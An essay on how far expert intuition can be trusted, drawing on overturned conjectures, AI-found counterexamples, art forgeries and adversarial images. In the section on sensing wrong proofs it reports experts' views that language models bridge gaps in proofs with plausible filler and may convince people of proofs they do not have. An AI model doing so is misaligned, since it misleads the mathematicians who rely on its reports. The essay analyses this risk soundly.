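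Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had used established methods and a computer program to count the cubics and got 2,682,549,425. Many mathematicians assumed the physicists were wrong. That summer, Ellingsrud and Strømme found a mistake in their program, corrected it and got 317,206,375. Alexander Givental proved the physicists' formula in 1996, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau proved it in 1997.

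The physicists had good reasons for confidence before any proof existed. Their method reproduced both known answers, and it kept producing whole numbers after the divisions by 8, 27 and so on, which would have been a strange coincidence if the method were wrong. The mathematicians' method was sound in principle, but their program contained an error.

### Where intuition failed

From the early 1890s, Italian geometers such as Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques classified surfaces defined by polynomial equations, relying heavily on geometric intuition. Much of their classification was correct. Francesco Severi and others then applied the same style to harder problems, and false claims accumulated. For example, Severi claimed that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, a kind of sharp point, but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

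According to Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), the Italian school of algebraic geometry "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation", and as late as 1946 André Weil felt he had to defend his interest in the field. The Italians tended to reason about a typical curve or surface and assume that special cases would behave like it. The founders could check this assumption against many surfaces they knew well. Their successors knew fewer examples, and because their culture tolerated gaps in proofs, they didn't get the feedback that skilled intuition needs.

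A mistaken belief about prime numbers had much more evidence behind it. The logarithmic integral, li(x), is a smooth formula that estimates how many primes there are up to x. It is very accurate, and always slightly too high in every case that anyone has computed:

| x | Primes up to x | Amount by which li(x) is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 10 |
| 1 million | 78,498 | 130 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 1,701 |
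| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 |

Mathematicians came to believe that li(x), an estimate of the number of primes up to x, is always too high. In 1914 the British mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often as x increases.

The error in the estimate has two main parts. One is a steady excess of about √x / ln x. The other is a sum of infinitely many waves with different periods, which usually cancel one another well enough for the excess to dominate. Sometimes enough waves line up to overcome it. Littlewood showed that the waves' peaks grow relative to the excess about as fast as ln ln ln x, which rises only from about 1.2 to 1.9 as x goes from a trillion to 10³¹⁶. The first reversal anyone has located is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, under some assumptions about the waves,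 that the number of primes exceeds the estimate for only about one part in four million of the number line, measured on a logarithmic scale. The pattern people noticed was real and almost always holds, but they could not have found the exceptions by counting.

The Mertens conjecture of 1897 failed for a similar reason. It concerns a total computed from the whole numbers up to n, leaving out any that are divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. Each remaining number adds 1 to the total if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. For n = 10 the total is −1. The conjecture was that the total, ignoring its sign, never exceeds √n. By 1985 computers had confirmed this for every n up to 7.8 billion, and after the first few dozen numbers the total had stayed below 60 percent of the limit.

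That year Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it. The total is also a sum of waves, and they used a computer to show that at some enormous n enough of the waves line up to push it past 1.06√n. Nobody knows a specific n for which this happens. Many number theorists already doubted the conjecture, because in 1942 Albert Ingham had shown that it would require unlikely relations between the waves' frequencies. Their judgment from theory was better than one based on billions of confirmed cases.

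### Whether to publish what nobody has proved

Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Quinn, a topologist, worried about the example set by physicists such as Edward Witten, who were getting striking mathematical results without proofs. They compared proof to experiment in science and called unproved reasoning "theoretical mathematics". They accepted that it had great successes, including famous conjectures that inspired whole fields, but they objected to mathematicians who presented such work as finished.

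Even a correct insight could then do harm, because other mathematicians would not know which parts to rely on, and whoever proved a claimed theorem would get little credit. Jaffe and Quinn gave an example from Jaffe's research. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians announced a result that Jaffe and two colleagues had been trying to prove. Jaffe's team resumed work only after two years without a proof from the Russians, and then found two proofs. The Russians later retracted their announcement. Jaffe and Quinn therefore wanted authors to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and to leave much of the credit for whoever supplied the proof.

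They also criticised William Thurston, an American geometer who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces but never published the whole proof. They called the claim "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" for many researchers. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that they had reduced mathematics to a single scale from speculation to rigour. He thought mathematicians were trying to advance human understanding, and that proofs were one way to do so. He had once proved a series of theorems about structures called foliations and written them up in the conventional way. Other people left the field, partly because the papers conveyed little of how he thought. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent his time on notes, lectures and students instead, and this work produced a community of people who could use and check his ideas.

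Other mathematicians also objected. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but said that mathematics would have been poorer if these rules had applied to Euler and Ramanujan. Saunders Mac Lane, in a reply quoted in *How Are Programs Found?* (2016), wrote that understanding develops in the order "intuition, trial, error, speculation, conjecture, proof".

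Thurston's intuition was sound. Others later wrote out full proofs of his theorem, and in 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman proved the broader conjecture behind it. Jaffe and Quinn had said that Thurston's insights seemed to be on target. They objected that readers could not tell a proved claim from an unproved one, and the later proofs don't answer that objection. Readers of an AI system's confident report may have the same difficulty.

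### A conjecture that few people tried to disprove

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. In one version of the proof ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

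Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Perhaps most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture, according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, had thought a little about the problem and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. His confidence came partly from a related conjecture about how few different distances n points can have. Erdős's conjecture would imply the related one, which other mathematicians had recently come close to proving.

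Proving a consequence of a conjecture supports the conjecture, but often only weakly. Suppose someone thinks a conjecture has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that its consequence is 80 percent likely to hold even if the conjecture is false. Once the consequence is proved, the conjecture's probability rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56 percent. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that mathematicians revise their beliefs in roughly this way, and that they are really judging whether there is likely to be a reason for a statement to be true.

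A few people did look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman tried using number fields, which are number systems larger than the fractions, and gave up. The successful approach used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated fields. Tsimerman had thought of this but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Will Sawin explains that the approach looked hopeless because the natural first step is to replace the number system behind Erdős's grid with another fixed one, and every choice gives exactly the same bound. Someone could therefore have tried several without seeing any sign of progress.

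Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time the experts spent studying the AI's, but nobody had a reason to assemble one. The experts' wrong guess therefore mattered mainly because it determined what they worked on. *Guessing the Truth*, a 2010 blog post, describes a similar case. The topologist Erik Zeeman tried for almost ten years to prove that certain knots cannot be untied, then one day tried to prove the opposite and succeeded within hours.

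### A counterexample that came before its explanation

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place, and another polynomial map can reverse it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Writing u for 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

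u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is always −2, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0).

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was less surprising than the unit distance result. A 2004 blog post, *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture*, says that many people did not believe the conjecture for more than two variables. A 2015 book quoted on Harvard's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* page says that people widely believed it in two dimensions, where it is still open, and suspected that it was false in higher ones. The experts' suspicion was right, but it had not led them to the counterexample, which is short enough to fit in a social media post.

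Checking the example takes minutes. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with a proof-checking program the day after the announcement. It is harder to understand why the example exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) says it looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant of such a map would normally contain more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, and here they all cancel.

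Other people soon found a geometric explanation, and the mathematician Terence Tao rewrote it to leave as few unexplained coincidences as possible. He starts with the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic t(t − 1)(t − 2) is the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. So the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic sends three different pairs, ignoring differences of scale, to the same cubic, and the cubic alone doesn't determine which pair it came from.

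If the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, a small change to them moves each root only slightly, so someone who knows roughly where the roots were can still tell which one belonged to the linear polynomial. The map is therefore reversible near each pair but not overall, which is the combination that the conjecture ruled out. Tao requires a quantity called the resultant to equal 1, which prevents the two polynomials from sharing a root and fixes the scale.

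The conjecture is about maps on ordinary space, but these pairs form a curved four-dimensional space that is not equivalent to it. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice. One special kind of slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and a change of variables turns the multiplication map into Alpöge's formula. Tao can verify this last step by calculation but has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

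Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, wanted an explanation of this kind. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’ as AI* (Roytburg, 2026), he says that one can check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao's account shows that experts can sometimes build such a story within days of getting an answer they could not have predicted. It helped that the answer was short and that they already knew it was right.

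### Sensing that a proof is wrong

A long argument is harder to judge. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the Jacobian conjecture has a history of false proofs, including some by the distinguished mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, whose errors were subtle. In 2004 Mel Hochster, an expert in the field, announced lectures on a colleague's proof, which also failed. His message, which Agol (2004) forwarded in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, was headed "The Jacobian conjecture in the plane is solved".

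Mathematicians have cues for spotting bad proofs. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a half-serious list of ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong. Some are superficial, such as not using TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics. Others concern the argument, such as using a method that would also prove something false. An AI system can easily avoid the superficial signs, so a mathematician who relies on them may be worse at judging AI-written proofs than human-written ones.

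Kevin Buzzard, who works on computer-checked proofs, told Roytburg in July 2026 that language models tend to bridge gaps in long proofs with plausible-sounding filler. Unlike a human colleague, a model doesn't risk its reputation by doing this. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this. Victor Wang, another of the nine who studied the unit distance proof, points out that checking went smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages. People might have been less willing to work through the details of a longer one. These are experienced people's impressions, and none of them gives a count of how many flawed proofs mathematicians caught or missed.

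### Remembered intuitions are a selected sample

Wood also warns that the unit distance result does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. The history of human intuition has the same problem. People retell Euler's leap because it succeeded and the Mertens conjecture because it failed so late and so surprisingly, but thousands of ordinary hunches, right and wrong, went unrecorded. Even Ramanujan's notebooks are a selection, because he did much of his work on a slate and copied down only the results he wanted to keep. Counting the hits and misses in this history is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a good mathematician's hunch is right.

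Predictions made in advance are better evidence. In 1956 physicists were considering whether the laws of nature distinguish left from right. Most doubted it, and symmetry had been a reliable guide in physics, although it can also make a wrong answer feel correct. Richard Feynman bet the physicist Norman Ramsey $50 to $1 that experiments would find no difference. Early in 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that radioactive cobalt nuclei emit more electrons in one direction than a mirror-symmetric law would allow, and Feynman paid. The odds he offered implied that he put his chance of being wrong at no more than about 2 percent. One lost bet doesn't show that he was overconfident, because someone who judged those odds correctly would still lose about one such bet in 50. He would have needed a record of many such bets to tell whether he was.

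## Experts fooled by forgers, con artists and altered images

Art experts, unlike mathematicians, often judge objects that someone may have made to deceive them. A forger can study what convinces an expert and build it into a fake. Forgery therefore shows how well intuition works when someone is trying to fool the expert.

### A Vermeer that confirmed a theory

In 1937 a lawyer asked Abraham Bredius, an 83-year-old authority on the Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer, to look at a painting of Christ with his disciples at Emmaus. In an article quoted on the reference site Essential Vermeer, Bredius called it perhaps Vermeer's masterpiece, "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer", and said he didn't need the signature to be convinced. The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam bought the painting for 520,000 guilders.

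The real painter was Han van Meegeren, a Dutch artist whose own work critics had dismissed. He took a seventeenth-century canvas and removed most of the picture, carefully preserving its cracks. Oil paint needs about 50 years to harden fully, so he mixed his pigments with Bakelite, a synthetic resin, and baked the canvas.

He chose his subject just as carefully. Experts could have compared a typical Vermeer interior with genuine ones in museums, so he painted a religious scene based on a composition by the Italian painter Caravaggio. Many scholars suspected that Vermeer had visited Italy and learned from Caravaggio's work. They also believed he had painted a series of pictures for a secret religious society, according to Richardson's *The Van Meegeren affair* (1950). The forgery fitted both theories, and in 1938 Time's *Art from a Linen Closet* called its likeness to a Caravaggio strong evidence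 that Vermeer had studied in Italy.

The forgery came to light only because van Meegeren confessed. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a "Vermeer" to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. He said he had painted it himself, but at first nobody believed him. A committee under the chemist Paul Coremans examined the paintings and found the modern resin. In genuine old paintings, the cracks on the surface match those in an X-ray, but RKD Studies' *Counting Vermeer* reports that van Meegeren's had many more cracks on the surface than in the X-ray.

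Han van Meegeren's later forgeries were much cruder than his *Supper at Emmaus*, yet they sold for even more. The Dutch state paid about 1.3 million guilders for *The Washing of the Feet*. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* describes the diary of Willy Auping, a museum curator who thought it absurd to believe that Vermeer had painted something so bad. He was right, but his opinion became known only decades later. Once experts had accepted the Emmaus picture as a Vermeer, a new forgery could pass by resembling it instead of a real Vermeer.

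### The Knoedler gallery

Starting in the 1990s, the Knoedler gallery in New York sold almost $70 million worth of forged Abstract Expressionist paintings, according to *Parties settle in Knoedler case* (Gilbert, 2016). They came from Glafira Rosales, a dealer who claimed to represent an anonymous collector who did not exist. Pei-Shen Qian, a Chinese artist living in Queens, had painted the works in the styles of Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and others. Rosales admitted in 2013 that all 63 of her paintings were fakes.

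The art historian Stephen Polcari testified in 2012 that he had never doubted the supposed Pollock and Rothko at the centre of the dispute. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, he said their quality and the variety of the whole group had convinced him. Perhaps the variety should have counted for less, since one forger can supply a whole group as easily as one collector can.

Rosales also provided a history for the paintings. She and the gallery said that David Herbert, who had known many of the artists, had helped the collector buy the works. Herbert had died in 1995, so he could not confirm or deny this, as Victoria Sears Goldman points out in a legal commentary. His surviving papers did not mention any of the paintings.

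Other warning signs required no expertise in art. The gallery paid $950,000 for a "Rothko" that it sold for $8.3 million, and the signature on one "Pollock" read "Pollok", according to Journal of Cultural Heritage Crime's *Fake, No Fortune [Part II]* (2021). The couple who bought the Rothko accused the gallery and its former director, Ann Freedman, of knowing that it was fake. The gallery and Freedman said that they had relied on experts' favourable opinions. The two sides settled in 2016 before the jury could decide, so it is unclear how far the gallery was a victim of the fraud.

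### The Getty kouros

A kouros is an ancient Greek statue of a standing naked youth. In 1983 one arrived in seven pieces at the J. Paul Getty Museum in California, which bought it in 1985 for $9.5 million. More than thirty experts had inspected it, and some had raised doubts about its proportions and mixture of styles. Laboratory tests seemed to resolve these doubts, because the marble's surface had lost magnesium, which scientists believed could happen only naturally, over centuries (Brodie, 2012, *Getty Kouros*).

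Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, thought the statue was a fake as soon as he saw it. In Artnet News' *Artful Tom, a Memoir*, he recalls asking the curator whether the museum had already paid for it. He immediately listed his reasons, including a surface too pristine for its age, damage in suspiciously convenient places and feet in a different style from the stomach. Federico Zeri, an art historian on that museum's board, at first thought the statue "not so bad". His doubts grew as he looked, and the fingernails especially bothered him because they seemed too realistic for the sixth century BC.

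Later findings undermined the evidence of the statue's age. The surface layer turned out to be calcium oxalate, which forms when the marble reacts with oxalic acid. Lichens can produce this acid, but forgers also use it to clean stone. The ownership papers included a letter dated 1952 with a postal code that did not exist until 1972. In 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier found a smaller, undoubtedly fake torso that resembled the statue.

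This is weaker evidence for intuition than it may seem. Hoving wrote his account long afterwards, and he had already heard that a restorer had seen a photograph of someone making the statue. People also remember the doubters better than the experts who admired the statue. In the J. Paul Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993), the curator Marion True describes how her team tried and failed to prove the statue fake. Its stone came from a different block than the torso's, and its tool marks were consistent with ancient carving. Brunilde Ridgway, an archaeologist, objected that critics treated every familiar detail as copied and every unfamiliar one as a forger's mistake, so that no detail could count in the statue's favour.

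The museum took the kouros off display in 2018. Its director, Timothy Potts, told the New York Times "It's fake" (reprinted in Pulse Nigeria as *Five must-see artworks at the renovated Getty Villa*). But he also said that the museum had not definitively determined it to be a forgery, according to a Los Angeles Times article quoted by Looting Matters (2018). The statue's old label read "Greece (?) about 530 B.C. or modern forgery". Most experts now lean towards forgery.

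### Fabricated data and ordinary lies

The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön won his colleagues' trust with invented measurements. In 2001 he was an author on a new paper about every eight days, and leading journals published his reports of tiny transistors made from organic molecules. His graphs agreed very well with theory, which is normally a sign that an experiment has worked. In 2002 an outside committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and some of the curves he had presented as measurements came from equations. Other physicists had caught him by noticing identical random noise in graphs of supposedly different experiments.

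People are also poor at detecting ordinary lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, while guessing would give about 50. They recognised 47 percent of the lies but mistook 39 percent of the true statements for lies, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.2, compared with 1.14 for the radiologists who saw mammograms for half a second.

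*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, reports that people who assess credibility for a living are no better at it than others. Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to ask whether people look for the wrong signs or the signs are too weak. They found that people's judgments match the available signs quite well, but the signs are weak. Better intuition therefore can't help much unless an interviewer finds a way to make liars and honest people behave more differently.

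In these experiments, though, people usually judge strangers and have no facts to check. An investigator who can compare a suspect's story with phone records has much more evidence to use.

### How forgers make a cue worthless

Cracks in paint used to be good evidence of age because few new paintings had convincing ones. Van Meegeren made a new painting with old-looking cracks, and Schön made graphs that agreed with theory without doing the experiments. Both men produced a cue without the property it used to indicate.

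Suppose that 5 percent of the works offered for sale are fake. A critic approves 90 percent of genuine works and only 10 percent of fakes, because the fakes are clumsy. Then the forgers improve until the critic approves 90 percent of fakes as well. For every 1,000 works, the results are:

| | Clumsy fakes | Improved fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine works approved, out of 950 | 855 | 855 |
| Fakes approved, out of 50 | 5 | 45 |
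| Share of approved works that are fake | 0.6% | 5% |
| Share of rejected works that are fake | 32% | 5% |

At first, the critic's approval reduces the risk that a work is fake from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. After the forgers improve, approved and rejected works are both just as likely to be fake as works nobody has examined. The critic's d-prime has fallen from about 2.6 to zero, although the critic's eye, training and treatment of genuine works have not changed.

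A forger who makes works to fit an expert's favourite theory, as van Meegeren did, may produce fakes that experts like better than genuine works. If the critic approved 98 percent of fakes and a slightly smaller share of genuine works, approval would make a work slightly more likely to be fake.

Forgers can exploit a cue that nobody can describe, because they can find what satisfies a judge by trial and error, without knowing why it works. Van Meegeren tried a few Vermeer-style interiors before he turned to religious scenes, and he kept painting religious scenes once the first had sold. The clarity that readers take as a sign of truth can be abused in the same way, and so can whatever an AI system learns to display during training.

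### Successful forgeries go uncounted

Critics could adjust if they learned about their mistakes, but a forgery that fools everyone continues to be accepted as genuine. In the example above, if only three of the 45 approved fakes are ever discovered, the critic has three known mistakes in 900 approvals. That looks better than the five mistakes in 860 approvals when the forgers were clumsy, even though the critic's approval is now worthless.

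Van Meegeren told a reporter that if he died in jail, people would forget the affair and his paintings would become Vermeers again. Similarly, John Walsh, the Getty's director, wrote that if the museum's kouros was fake, its maker must have produced other very good works, and other museums might well have bought them.

Even when feedback arrives, it can be very late. The Getty bought a sculpture attributed to Paul Gauguin for around $4 million and received a private warning in 2002 that it was a fake, according to ArtsJournal's *Remember That Fake Gauguin The Getty Bought?*. The museum sent a researcher to Paris, who could not resolve the question. The museum took about 18 years after the warning to admit that the work was not by Gauguin. In the meantime, exhibitions around the world had shown it as his (Bailey, 2021, *Expert warned Getty Museum*).

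Undetected fakes also distort the set of examples experts learn from. Six of the fifteen "Vermeers" in a 1935 exhibition in Rotterdam were not by him, so visitors who studied the exhibition were learning his style partly from other people's work. After the van Meegeren affair, the art historian Arie Bob de Vries cut his list of Vermeer's paintings from 43 to 35. A student who had learned from the longer list might have mistaken a new forgery for a typical Vermeer because it resembled an older forgery.

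### Images altered to fool machines

Researchers can study the same problem under controlled conditions in computer vision. An adversarial example is an input altered to make an AI system misclassify it. A small change to the pixels of a photograph can make a neural network label a cat as a dog, while a person still sees a cat.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes that fool neural networks also affect people. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, adding a layer to the networks that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Thirty-eight people then saw images for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a scrambled pattern, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

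People made more mistakes on the altered images. To check that the changes had not simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to some images. People did better on these, although the amount of change was the same. In another test, neither of the labels people could choose was correct. For example, when shown an aeroplane altered so that the networks would label it a dog, people chose "dog" more often than chance would predict. When people could look for as long as they liked, the changes generally did not alter what they saw.

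Altered images still influence people when there is no time limit, though less. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. With the smallest change, which moved each pixel by at most two of 256 brightness levels, people chose the version the researchers expected in 52 percent of cases. A neural network that had not been used to make the images did so in 85.3 percent. Larger changes affected people more, but they still rarely mistook what a picture showed when asked to name it.

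Larger changes to a picture can make most people put it in a different category. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained to resist adversarial examples to guide changes to photographs. With the largest changes they focused on, people chose a category other than the original about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers altered photographs to look like a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. It is debatable whether these people were wrong, since the altered pictures contained visible features of the new animal.

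In all three studies, the researchers designed the changes with neural networks and hoped they would work on people. A forger who learns from what people buy aims directly at human judgment, so these results may understate what deliberate deception can do.

### Provenance, laboratories and other judges

Museums have good reason not to rely on the eye alone. They can also check provenance (the record of a work's past owners), run laboratory tests and consult several judges. Suppose the critic in the earlier example can no longer tell the forgers' fakes from genuine works, but a laboratory test catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine works. About 1 percent of the works that pass the test will be fake, compared with 5 percent of those the critic approves.

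Each of these checks can fail. The kouros came with forged letters and passed a test that scientists later found unreliable. Winterthur's *The Knoedler Gallery Case* reports that an examination of one of the Knoedler Rothkos found no pigment too modern for its supposed date. But a forger who faces all of these checks has to deceive several people who look at different things. The man who forged the 1952 letter may have known a great deal about Greek sculpture but overlooked the history of postal codes.

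Additional judges help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three critics each approve 10 percent of fakes and reject 10 percent of genuine works. If they rely on unrelated cues, only one fake in 1,000 will be approved by all three, but 27 percent of genuine works will be rejected by at least one. If they all rely on the same cue, they will approve the same fakes, and 10 percent will still get through.

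Apparent agreement among experts can also be misleading. The Knoedler gallery listed 11 experts who had viewed its Rothko. *Rothko specialist and son testify they never authenticated fake painting* (Gilbert, 2016) reports that two of them, a Rothko scholar and the painter's son, testified that they had never authenticated it. A buyer could easily have assumed that both thought it genuine. Experts may also keep their doubts to themselves, and The Art Newspaper's *Scholarly debate will be stifled after Knoedler* warns that the case has made it harder to discuss doubtful works openly.

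A machine might be a more independent judge than another person. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of neural networks confidently disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. A given network predicted people's choices no better than chance on the images designed to make it disagree with another network, while the majority view of other people predicted them about 86 percent of the time. People and machines evidently use somewhat different features, so a deception that works on one may fail on the other. But the researchers designed these images to divide the networks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a machine would catch a deception that fools people.

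## What people have learned from superhuman programs

Chess and Go professionals have trained for years with programs that play far better than they do. Tournament rules forbid them to consult a program during a game, so if their moves improve after they study with one, they have learned something from it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. There are too many possible games for a computer to search them all, and for a long time professionals playing by intuition were much better than any program. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, although he had expected to win all five.

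### The gap between human and program moves

Professionals could study new moves from AlphaGo's games but couldn't see why the program had chosen them. That changed in October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program. Anyone could run it, enter any position, and see its candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and how the game might continue.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, tested whether either event improved the play of Korean professionals. For each of 1.3 million moves from 2014 to early 2020, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position. They then used the program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves:

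gap = chance after the program's move − chance after the player's move.

If the program's move gives a 56 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 52, the gap is 4 percentage points. The gap averaged 3.5 points but was below 1.7 for half of all moves, so a minority of poor moves accounted for much of the total.

In 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used an AI program in an online tournament match and later confessed, which made it possible to check the measure against a known case of cheating. Over the first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.0 points in that match and 2.4 points in her 51 other matches.

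The professionals' gap barely changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed clearly after October 2017, but only in each player's first 50 moves of a game.

Other things might have improved their play at the same time, so in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the same team also looked at men doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little access to the programs. These players did not clearly improve. After October 2017, the gap shrank by 0.28 points more among players with access than among those without. Between AlphaGo's victory and that date, the difference was only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance.

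Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from seeing the program's reasoning, not its moves alone. The second part is less certain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the earlier period runs from an improvement of about 0.34 points to a decline of 0.18. AlphaGo's moves may therefore have helped as much as the later tools. Scientific American mentions one professional, Fan Hui, who improved after playing against AlphaGo.

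### Explanation or better feedback

It is also debatable whether the tools revealed any reasoning. They gave numbers and likely continuations, but never a reason such as "this group of stones is too weak to attack". *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as a source of feedback on whether a choice is good or bad. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, said that professionals used to replay games together and discuss which moves were mistakes. He thought the programs had made this almost pointless because they show how much each move changes the chance of winning.

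Programs that give a winning chance for every candidate move provide much better feedback than most experts ever get. Before these programs, a player learned for certain only who had won, after a couple of hundred moves by both sides. The winning chances are more like the task information that helped people in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis than like a bare result.

The continuations may have mattered too, because a professional who sees how the opponent would punish a move can often work out what is wrong with it. But the players got the winning chances, the continuations and unlimited practice at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers could have isolated the effect of the continuations by giving some players only the winning chances and others both.

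Practice alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Choi and colleagues found no gain after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program much weaker than the professionals. But in *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that early chess computers helped players by substituting for scarce human training partners. According to Choi and colleagues, only players weaker than the computers benefited.

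The date of the improvement is also uncertain. Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from several countries, and found that the average gap in the first 30 moves fell by 0.76 points from about 2.5. They date the change from February 2017, when Leela, an earlier open program, received a major update. This is eight months earlier than the date in the Korean study. They estimate that the improvement grew by about 0.12 points a quarter, and such a gradual change is hard to attribute to any one release. Some of it could even be a delayed effect of AlphaGo's games, if players needed time to learn from them.

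### Younger players and opening moves

Players under about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Choi and colleagues think younger people are more willing and better able to learn from the programs, but the researchers had no record of how much each player used the programs. They also had no clean control group, because older players could use the programs too.

The younger players also won more of their games against older players, up from 53.1 percent in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. Win rates are useful evidence because they don't depend on a program's evaluation of the moves. Part of the rise may have other causes, since young professionals are often still improving. After adjusting for differences between players, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points.

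The gains were largest early in the game. The younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.20 points a move over the first 30 moves but 0.05 over the first 180, which implies an average of about 0.02 over moves 31 to 180.

Choi and colleagues suggest that programs help most in the opening because players then have many options that are hard to evaluate. Shin, Kim and Kim point out that middle-game positions are complex and differ greatly between games, which makes it hard to learn anything general from them. Openings are more alike, so players have more chances to use what they learned from the program. This similarity also means that players could have improved by memorising the program's moves.

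### Whether players only memorised

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They scored the first 60 moves of each game with KataGo, a superhuman program. The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

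Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. Before the programs arrived, these new moves were on average 0.6 points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they were only 0.1 points worse.

Three of the team's checks suggest that players did more than memorise the best moves:

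- About 40 percent of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players responded better even when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, which would have interrupted any sequence they had memorised.

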